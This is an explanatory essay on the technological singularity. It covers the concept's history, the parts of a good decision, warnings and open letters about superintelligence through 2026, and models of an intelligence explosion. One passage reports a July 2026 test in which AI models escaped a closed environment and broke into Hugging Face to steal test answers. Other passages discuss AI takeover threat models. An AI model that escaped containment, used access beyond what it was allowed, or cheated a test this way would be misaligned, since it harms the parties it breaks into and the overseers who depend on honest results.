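# Will machines surpass human decision-making? The singularity and the "humans versus machines" framing

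## What do "singularity" and "better decision" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. For decades, mainly mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. Since about 2014, prominent scientists and technology executives have warned the wider public that machines will outthink people, who may then lose control of their own affairs. Others reject the idea of a contest between humans and machines. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that "us versus the machines" misdescribes how good decisions are made, because they come from groups of people and machines together.

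The warnings mostly concern intelligence in general, while Goldberg's reply concerns decisions. Neither "singularity" nor "better decision" has one settled meaning.

### Where the word came from

Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, brought the word "singularity" into the discussion. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function tends to no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam knew this meaning but did not explain how literally he meant the term. His sentence does not mention thinking machines, and it directly follows von Neumann's remark that humanity's interests might change and its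 curiosity about science might cease.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit this condition.

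Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Writers today call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They call his loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more capable successors with little human help.

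Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and novelist, applied Ulam's word to Good's machine. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that this transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, also describes the writing problem behind the idea. Vinge felt that he could not set a realistic story more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

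Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) turned the writer's problem into a forecast with dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Natural selection solves problems slowly because it has to test each solution in the world. People run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

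He also asked what "greater than human" would mean. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running a million times faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, not just in speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight.

Only one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity has computers overtaking people by themselves. In the other three, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so close that users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He proposed chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer, and decision-support programs that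 take guidance from their users as well as giving it. The singularity literature therefore included the idea of people and machines working together from early on. Vinge was still not optimistic about control, and wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, went furthest towards dissolving the contest. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. At its end he expected no distinction between human and machine. The forecast rests on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the rate of progress doubles every decade. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If one counts in years of progress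 at the pace of the year 2000, the ten decades of the twentieth century come to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512), or about 20 years. The ten decades of the twenty-first come to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000. Those are the totals that Kurzweil gives, and the factor of a thousand between them comes entirely from the assumed doubling. Since nobody has an agreed unit for "progress", the doubling is hard to check. (Kurzweil also prints Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and finds exponential growth in it, though Ulam wrote only of acceleration.)

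In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his date of about 2045 and explained that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. He means that the shift will be too radical for people to grasp with their present intelligence, not that rates of change will become infinite. He still expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

### Three claims under one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature, one of which places it at the moment when growth starts to slow down. Sandberg found three main groups, the same ones the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already used to sort the discussion. The first is accelerating change, Kurzweil's claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future. The second is the intelligence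 explosion, Good's claim that minds able to improve minds start a cycle of improvement that speeds up. The third is the prediction horizon, Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what happens once something smarter than they are is shaping events.

Sandberg discusses an equation that distinguishes acceleration from explosion. In X′ = gX^φ, X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so the stock doubles at equal intervals for ever and no date on the curve is special. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ = 2 it takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes ten years, all the others together take another ten, and the curve reaches infinity after twenty. Few if any writers think infinite progress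 plausible. Sandberg argues that such a model may describe growth well for a time and then break down as some factor left out of it takes over. Whether φ is above 1 for AI research is an empirical question that neither Good's argument nor Kurzweil's trend settles.

The three claims support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's smooth curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099 contradicts the horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. That person also contradicts the explosion claim, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons and would leave the old curve. The explosion and horizon claims also conflict, because saying that the self-improvement loop will run up to the limits of physics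 already predicts something beyond the horizon.

Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005, after inflation. This is good evidence that computing is accelerating, but it doesn't show whether a machine can design its own successor, which an intelligence explosion requires.

Calling the singularity a "point" is imprecise. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes a very short time, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. During a soft takeoff, informed people could disagree about whether the singularity had started.

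### What goes into a decision

A machine could surpass people in intelligence without taking over their decisions. A decision is a choice among options that rests on predictions, a goal or values, and someone's authority to choose. Somebody also has to answer for the result.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), separates the parts of a choice using the example of a doctor whose patient has a mass in the liver. The doctor can leave the mass alone or do an invasive examination, which would identify a cancer with certainty and remove it if necessary. From a scan, a machine might predict a 66.6 percent chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3 percent chance that it is malignant, and a 0.1 percent chance that it is not real.

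The doctor cannot decide from these figures alone. In economists' notation, a decision maker picks the action x that maximizes ∫u(x, θ) dF(θ|s), where θ is the true state of the liver, s is the scan, F(θ|s) gives the probabilities given the scan, and u(x, θ) is how good or bad action x would be if θ were true. A better scanner improves F, but someone still has to supply u. Suppose a patient counts a missed cancer as k times as bad as a needless operation. The expected harm is then 0.333 × k if she leaves the mass alone and 0.667 if she has the operation, so she should have it if k is greater than about 2. A healthy forty-year-old might put k at 50. A frail ninety-year-old with the same scan, for whom any operation is dangerous, might put k below 2 and should then not have the operation.

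Authority to make a decision is also separate from skill at making it. In most countries the doctor may recommend an operation, and an adult who is able to decide may refuse it. Accountability lies with people and institutions. The doctor answers to the patient, a licensing board and perhaps a court, and the hospital answers for the equipment it buys. A machine that estimated the chance of cancer better than any radiologist would not therefore have the right to operate on anyone. Conversely, the patient has full authority to refuse but may be very bad at estimating the odds.

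Agrawal and colleagues call the work of finding u "judgment". Judgment is easy when the prediction is certain. For example, a bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent refuses it. When the bank is unsure, it has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In their model, better prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult. Better prediction may also change who does the judging. If a machine reads the scan, the radiologist may no longer be the best person to judge whether a biopsy is worthwhile, and that task may pass to someone involved later in the patient's care.

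They assumed that only people can supply judgment because, when they presented the work in 2017, AI could not work out a person's values outside simple closed experiments. Language models have since weakened that assumption. A model can question a patient about her fears and plans and estimate which treatment she would choose, perhaps better than a hurried doctor. But that estimate is still a prediction, which is different from her consent. Better AI can turn much of what was once judgment into prediction without changing who has the right to choose.

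### Better than whom, and by what measure?

Researchers who ask whether machines decide better can compare a person alone, a machine alone, and a person with a machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that on the same scans doctors are right 80 percent of the time, a machine is right 90 percent of the time, and doctors who see the machine's output are right 85 percent of the time. This is augmentation, because the doctors do better with the machine than alone. It is not synergy, which requires the pair to do better than both the doctors alone and the machine alone. Supporters of human-machine teams could accurately cite the five-point gain over doctors alone, while supporters of automation could accurately cite the five-point loss compared with the machine alone.

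Which comparison matters depends on what a hospital can do. If the law requires a doctor to read every scan, the useful question is whether the machine helps the doctor. If the machine may read scans unattended, the doctor's time is justified only by synergy or by some benefit other than accuracy.

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the answer turns out to be right. It can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A rule that labels everybody healthy is right 990 times, an accuracy of 99 percent, but finds no cancers. A doctor who finds 9 of the 10 and raises false alarms over 50 healthy patients is right 949 times, or 94.9 percent, and so scores lower than the rule. If a missed cancer is k times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's errors are as bad as 10k false alarms and the doctor's are as bad as k + 50, so the doctor does better whenever k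 is above about 5.6. Somebody has to choose k before the scoring starts, and the ranking depends on that choice.

When a machine gives probabilities, they also need to be calibrated. For example, about a third of the masses it rates at a one-in-three chance of malignancy should prove malignant. A machine could rank patients correctly by their likelihood of cancer and still overstate every probability. The liver patient, who wanted surgery only if the odds passed a threshold, could then agree to an operation she would refuse if she knew the true odds.

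One bad result does not prove that a decision was bad. A patient who declines surgery when the odds are two to one that her mass is benign may have chosen well even if it turns out to be cancer, so a fair test of decision-making needs many cases. Even with many cases, we can judge only the parts of a decision that later facts settle. A laboratory can determine whether a mass was malignant, but not whether a ninety-year-old patient was right to fear the operation more than the cancer.

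## Who has warned that machines will surpass us, and what did they claim?

People who warn the public about machines seldom point to scored cases like the liver scans. They make as many as four separate claims about the future of machines in general: that machines will become more capable than people, that people will lose control of them, that this will happen soon, and that the result will be very good or very bad. Someone can accept any of these claims and doubt the rest, although news reports often treat them as a single warning.

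### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

*Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent in May 2014, was an early warning. Hawking, a Cambridge physicist, wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, and the four urged readers not to dismiss the idea of such a machine as science fiction.

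They argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine like this could set off Good's intelligence explosion. They warned that it might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term, they argued, the effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

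The physics argument shows only that such machines are possible, and the authors gave no date for them. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in history and perhaps the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", so they did not predict disaster. Ken Goldberg left out this condition when he quoted the sentence in an October 2015 *Nature* review of three books on robots. *Countering singularity sensationalism* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted the passage.

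In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students at MIT that if he had to guess at the biggest threat to human existence, it was "probably" AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published his words at length. Musk thought national or international regulators should perhaps oversee the technology. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, recalling stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is wrongly sure he can control the demon. The comparison is only about control and gives no reason to think that machines will become so powerful.

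Hawking gave a reason that December, when a reporter asked him about new software for the system he used to speak. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he answered in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said full AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. This comparison leaves out faster ways people improve, such as schooling, science and better tools, including AI, so his argument works only if machines improve faster than people who use them.

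The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and was more hopeful. He too expected full AI within a few decades but, unlike Hawking, thought people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". He acknowledged that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined in on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how great a threat "machine superintelligence" would be, as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reported. Gates expected machines to do many jobs for us at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. He thought their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about "a few decades after that", which was later than many headlines implied. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people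 were unconcerned.

Some specialists were openly impatient with these warnings. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015". Days before Gates spoke, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft's research division had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks, according to The Week's report *Bill Gates*. Yet Horvitz had signed an open letter on AI safety that same month.

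He could do both because of how the letter was worded. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January, with more than 70 signatories; the organisers later counted over 11,000. The letter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), takes its passage on AI's benefits almost word for word from the *Independent* article but leaves out the explosive transition and the threat to humanity. Signatories asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, saying that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". They loosely described intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. Musk, Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student. We can therefore infer almost nothing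 from a signature about whether someone expected machines to take over.

Of these speakers, only the four who wrote in *The Independent* used the word "singularity", once, and they credited it to Vinge. Commentators applied it to the rest. David Reid, a computer scientist at Liverpool Hope University, applied it to Hawking's remarks. His *Professor Hawking's Second Singularity* defined it as the point where AI exceeds human "intellectual capacity and control". This definition combines two claims, so anyone who expects very capable machines seems to expect the loss of control as well.

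### Calls to stop

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, published an open letter to AI laboratories. It asked them all to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Musk, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

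The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes a more cautious claim about capability than Hawking's. Its signatories wrote that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They asked whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and insisted that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This last objection would apply even to a perfectly safe machine, because it concerns who has the authority to build it.

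Two months later some of those leaders signed a warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that the world should treat preventing human extinction by AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but not Meta's leaders.

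The sentence contains no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, and no request that any company stop anything. Its brevity helped the head of an AI company and a critic of AI companies agree on it. The Center went further in its own headline and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but listing two dangers together as priorities does not mean they are equally likely. TechTarget reported the objection that society should deal with the AI bias that already exists. Someone could accept that argument about where to direct effort and still think extinction possible.

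In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* dropped the pause letter's six-month limit and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Like the pause letter, the statement treats safety and public consent as separate conditions. According to a note above the text, many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

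The signatories were more varied than those of any earlier appeal. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the same month, lists eight Nobel laureates, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The political figures include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. The Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

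### What the American public has told pollsters

Signatures come from people who sought out a petition, so they do not measure public opinion. Polls measure it better, but their results depend heavily on the question asked.

In the press release for its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, but it did not give the pollster or the exact question. Respondents might have been thinking of killer robots, mass unemployment or faked news, and only the first is close to what Hawking feared. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported that nearly 70 percent of US voters, and 70 percent of Republicans, thought it extremely or very important that someone oversee AI companies. A voter who believes that machines will never match people could still agree, out of concern for privacy or children.

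Both organisations campaign on AI risk and chose figures that suited them. The two results suggest that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want rules for the firms that make it, but they don't show how many people expect machines to surpass us.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In 2026 company heads took up the word "singularity", which commentators had already been using. Musk had used it since January, and on 22 July he wrote that "we are in the Singularity". In May, Hassabis said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast, published on 25 July, that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

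News outlets defined the singularity differently when they reported Altman's claim. The Straits Times described it as the moment when technology surpasses human intelligence and control, and Axios as the point when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* described it as the moment when AI gets better than people at generating results. Altman may well be right by that last definition, since Yaniv Romano, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, told the newspaper that AI already solves mathematical problems that people cannot. Solving those problems is little evidence that technology has surpassed human control, which The Straits Times' definition requires.

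Altman had been more careful in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he described AI's help with research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam presented this passage alongside the podcast remark and collected replies from researchers. Russell doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, since Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and compared the singularity with the edge of a black hole, which a falling traveller may cross without noticing.

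The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term "singularity", and wrote that "we can perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quoted both Marcus and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of a singularity "made up". Huang rejected the idea even though he had said in March that machines had, in effect, already reached human-level general intelligence, a claim Marcus rejects. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the question of whether machines will surpass us. They argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

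The debate intensified after a test in July, when OpenAI's models, with safeguards deliberately lowered, escaped from a closed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test answers. James Barrat, who writes about AI risk, took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Riemer and Peter blamed poor security at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge pointed out that the models' aim, a high score, never changed.

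His observation bears on the economist Ajay Agrawal's reply to Altman. Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Even if Agrawal is right, the people who set this objective did not want a break-in, so a machine without desires of its own can still do serious damage if its goal is badly chosen.

Days later, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems might become too capable for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Shivam explained in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they wanted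 governments to be able to slow development later. This was a weaker request than the one reported by the Straits Times, which described the statement as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models. Amodei signed. Altman did not, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

### The alarm in the autumn of 2026

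Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported both remarks and asked other researchers for their views. Tegmark thought the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if companies raced without restriction to build billions of superintelligent robots. But Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of people. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected machines to need years, perhaps decades, to match people in all areas, and said people are still better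 at multitasking.

Two months later Christiano, who had been a graduate student in 2015, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Hinton, for whom the series is named, introduced him. Christiano had helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, had led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sat on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. He spoke for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

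Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "calling the shots" on Earth as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. His claim is about who decides, so a takeover could happen even if the machines' decisions were poor by human standards. He also described an "escalating conflict" between people and the systems they build, so the "us versus the machines" framing is his own.

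He acknowledged that his figures, like any others, are opinions, because no model or comparable past event can supply a probability. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the risk at "something like a coin flip". He did not expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the risk was much lower, but he still considered it "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) noted that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years, if the first passes safely. A 15 percent risk is high for a catastrophe, as it would be for a bridge collapse, but he still expects the catastrophe not to happen.

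The numbers from Hubinger, Tegmark and Christiano are therefore not estimates of the same event. Hubinger's refers to everyone dying within ten years, while Tegmark's refers to loss of control over several decades and assumes an unrestricted race. Christiano's coin-flip estimate also assumes a race, but his September figures do not.

Infobae also reported the technology site Gizmodo's suspicion that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Altman and Musk sell AI, and investors may like to hear that the singularity has come. These motives are good reasons to check the evidence, but they cannot show that the claims are false.

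### Where optimists and alarmed speakers agree

Separating the four claims shows that the speakers divide in more than one place.

| Speaker | Will machines surpass people? | Will people lose control? | When? | Good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, 2014 | Yes, once full AI exists | Probably, unless they learn to avoid it | No date | The best or the worst event in history |
| Gates, 2015 | Yes | A serious concern | Decades away | Good at first, with sound management |
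| Altman, 2026 | Yes | Developers may have to slow down | It has begun | "Hugely positive" |
| Christiano, 2026 | Yes | High risk | Within three years, possibly one | Terrible |
| Mitchell, 2026 | They are nowhere near it | No estimate | Many years away | Clear benefits, doubts about companies' methods |
| Marcus, 2026 | Not yet | No, people can switch AI off | Not this decade | Doubts the promised abundance |

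Altman is more optimistic than Christiano, and Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) reported that he expects a "hugely positive" transition. But both think that machines are about to become more capable than people and that developers may have to slow down. They disagree mainly about control, as Hawking and Carpenter did in 2014. Agreement between optimists and pessimists that superhuman machines are coming is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of them work in the same few companies and look at the same results.

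Marcus disagrees with both about AI's capabilities, but he signed the pause letter in 2023, so a person can doubt that machines are about to surpass us and still want companies to stop. Mitchell made her remark in September. According to Christiano, AI then advanced mathematics more in October than the field had advanced in the previous decade. That weakens any claim that AI cannot do original intellectual work, but it does not refute Mitchell's claim, which was about general ability.

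The claim that this will happen soon depends mostly on one mechanism, which people on both sides consider important. West told CBS News to watch for AI that learns independently and acts on what it learns. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covered Christiano's second lecture, in which he asked what would follow if machine learning had a month like the one mathematics had just had. He thought this could happen but conceded that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power.

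## Is a runaway intelligence explosion likely, and has it begun?

Machine learning produces AI, so a burst of machine-made discoveries in that field could start Good's loop. Whether the loop runs away or levels off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. For decades philosophers had to argue about this by analogy. Since 2025, economists and AI companies have had some measurements, but these are patchy and do not all support the same conclusion.

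### The argument in premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out conditions that Good had left unstated. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build an AI about as intelligent as they are.
2. Extending the same methods will produce an AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
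4. No disaster, shortage or deliberate decision interrupts the process.
5. Therefore machines will become far more intelligent than any person.

By "far more" Chalmers meant at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for the steps after it, so someone who finds talk of 2027 absurd could still accept the whole argument. His argument also assumes that nobody interrupts the process, so a treaty that stopped AI research would prevent the explosion without refuting him. Chalmers described machines improving machines, but some researchers expect any explosion to be social, with many people and AI agents improving one another.

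Most of the dispute concerns the premise about proportionate gains. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate through repeated rounds of improvement. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater skill at designing machines. Both objections are sound, and they remove Chalmers's evidence for the premise, but they do not show that it is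 false.

### How much the strength of the feedback matters

Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge shows what is at stake in that premise if I, the intelligence of the best AI in whatever unit one likes, takes the place of knowledge:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here c sets the starting speed of improvement, and r, like Sandberg's φ, measures how strongly the AI's present intelligence feeds back into further improvement. When I doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 4 if r is 2. Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so AI initially improves at 10 percent a year in every case.

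| Feedback | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| r = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| r = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10 | infinite |

With r at 0.5, AI keeps improving, but its growth rate falls from 10 percent a year to under 7 percent by the tenth year. With r at 1, the rate stays at 10 percent. With r at 2, the rate rises, and the curve goes from 10 to infinity during the tenth year. Yet after one year the three curves differ by less than 1 percent, so an observer with a year of data could not tell whether growth was slowing or accelerating toward an explosion.

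Limits such as the supply of chips and electricity would stop the last case before it reached infinity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found a more specific obstacle. The equation assumes continuous improvement, but a laboratory has to run experiments and train a new model before that model can help with the next one.

If the gains arrive in yearly steps, intelligence never becomes infinite, but its growth still accelerates sharply. With r again at 2, intelligence goes from 1 to 1.1 in the first year and to 1.22 in the second. After ten years, when the continuous version is infinite, the stepped version has reached only 6.1, but after fifteen years it is about 16,000.

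Ord proved that growth in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than three months, at most four fit into a year, and growth stays finite however large each gain is. Long training runs are one reason to expect such a minimum. Chan, Winter and colleagues put them at three months or more in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). However, companies can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

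Ord notes that many recent models of the loop measure efficiency, meaning how many AI workers a given stock of chips can run, rather than intelligence. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind very fast would produce human insight, and more copies of the same mind may not add up to a better one either. Ord regards these models as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

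### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that fast growth would last until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than us. Research usually gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

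Curves that shoot upwards often flatten. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a runaway curve to world population growth and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Their paper's title gave the day as Friday 13 November. That day has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

The semiconductor figure also supports the case for an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for four decades while research productivity fell, because the industry increased its research effort enough to make up for the decline. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra effort. The dispute is then about whether the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, which researchers could in principle measure.

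*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) made this the central test. Economists who study it also call the quantity they estimate r, but they define it differently, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips run 2.8 times as many AI researchers and the next doubling of effort comes sooner. If r is 0.7, they run only 1.6 times as many and progress slows. The dividing line is 1, as in the growth equation.

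In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

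But the uncertainty ranges of these estimates extend below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data on both research effort and its results very imperfect. The estimates are also based on research by people, so applying them to a workforce of machines is a guess. They are reason to think an explosion is plausible, but only weak evidence that it is probable.

Chips may be the tighter limit, because researchers need them to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Their answer depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. If they can, labour can largely replace chips, but if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, chips limit progress and better software alone cannot start an explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include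 Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, say that nobody yet has the data to tell which case holds.

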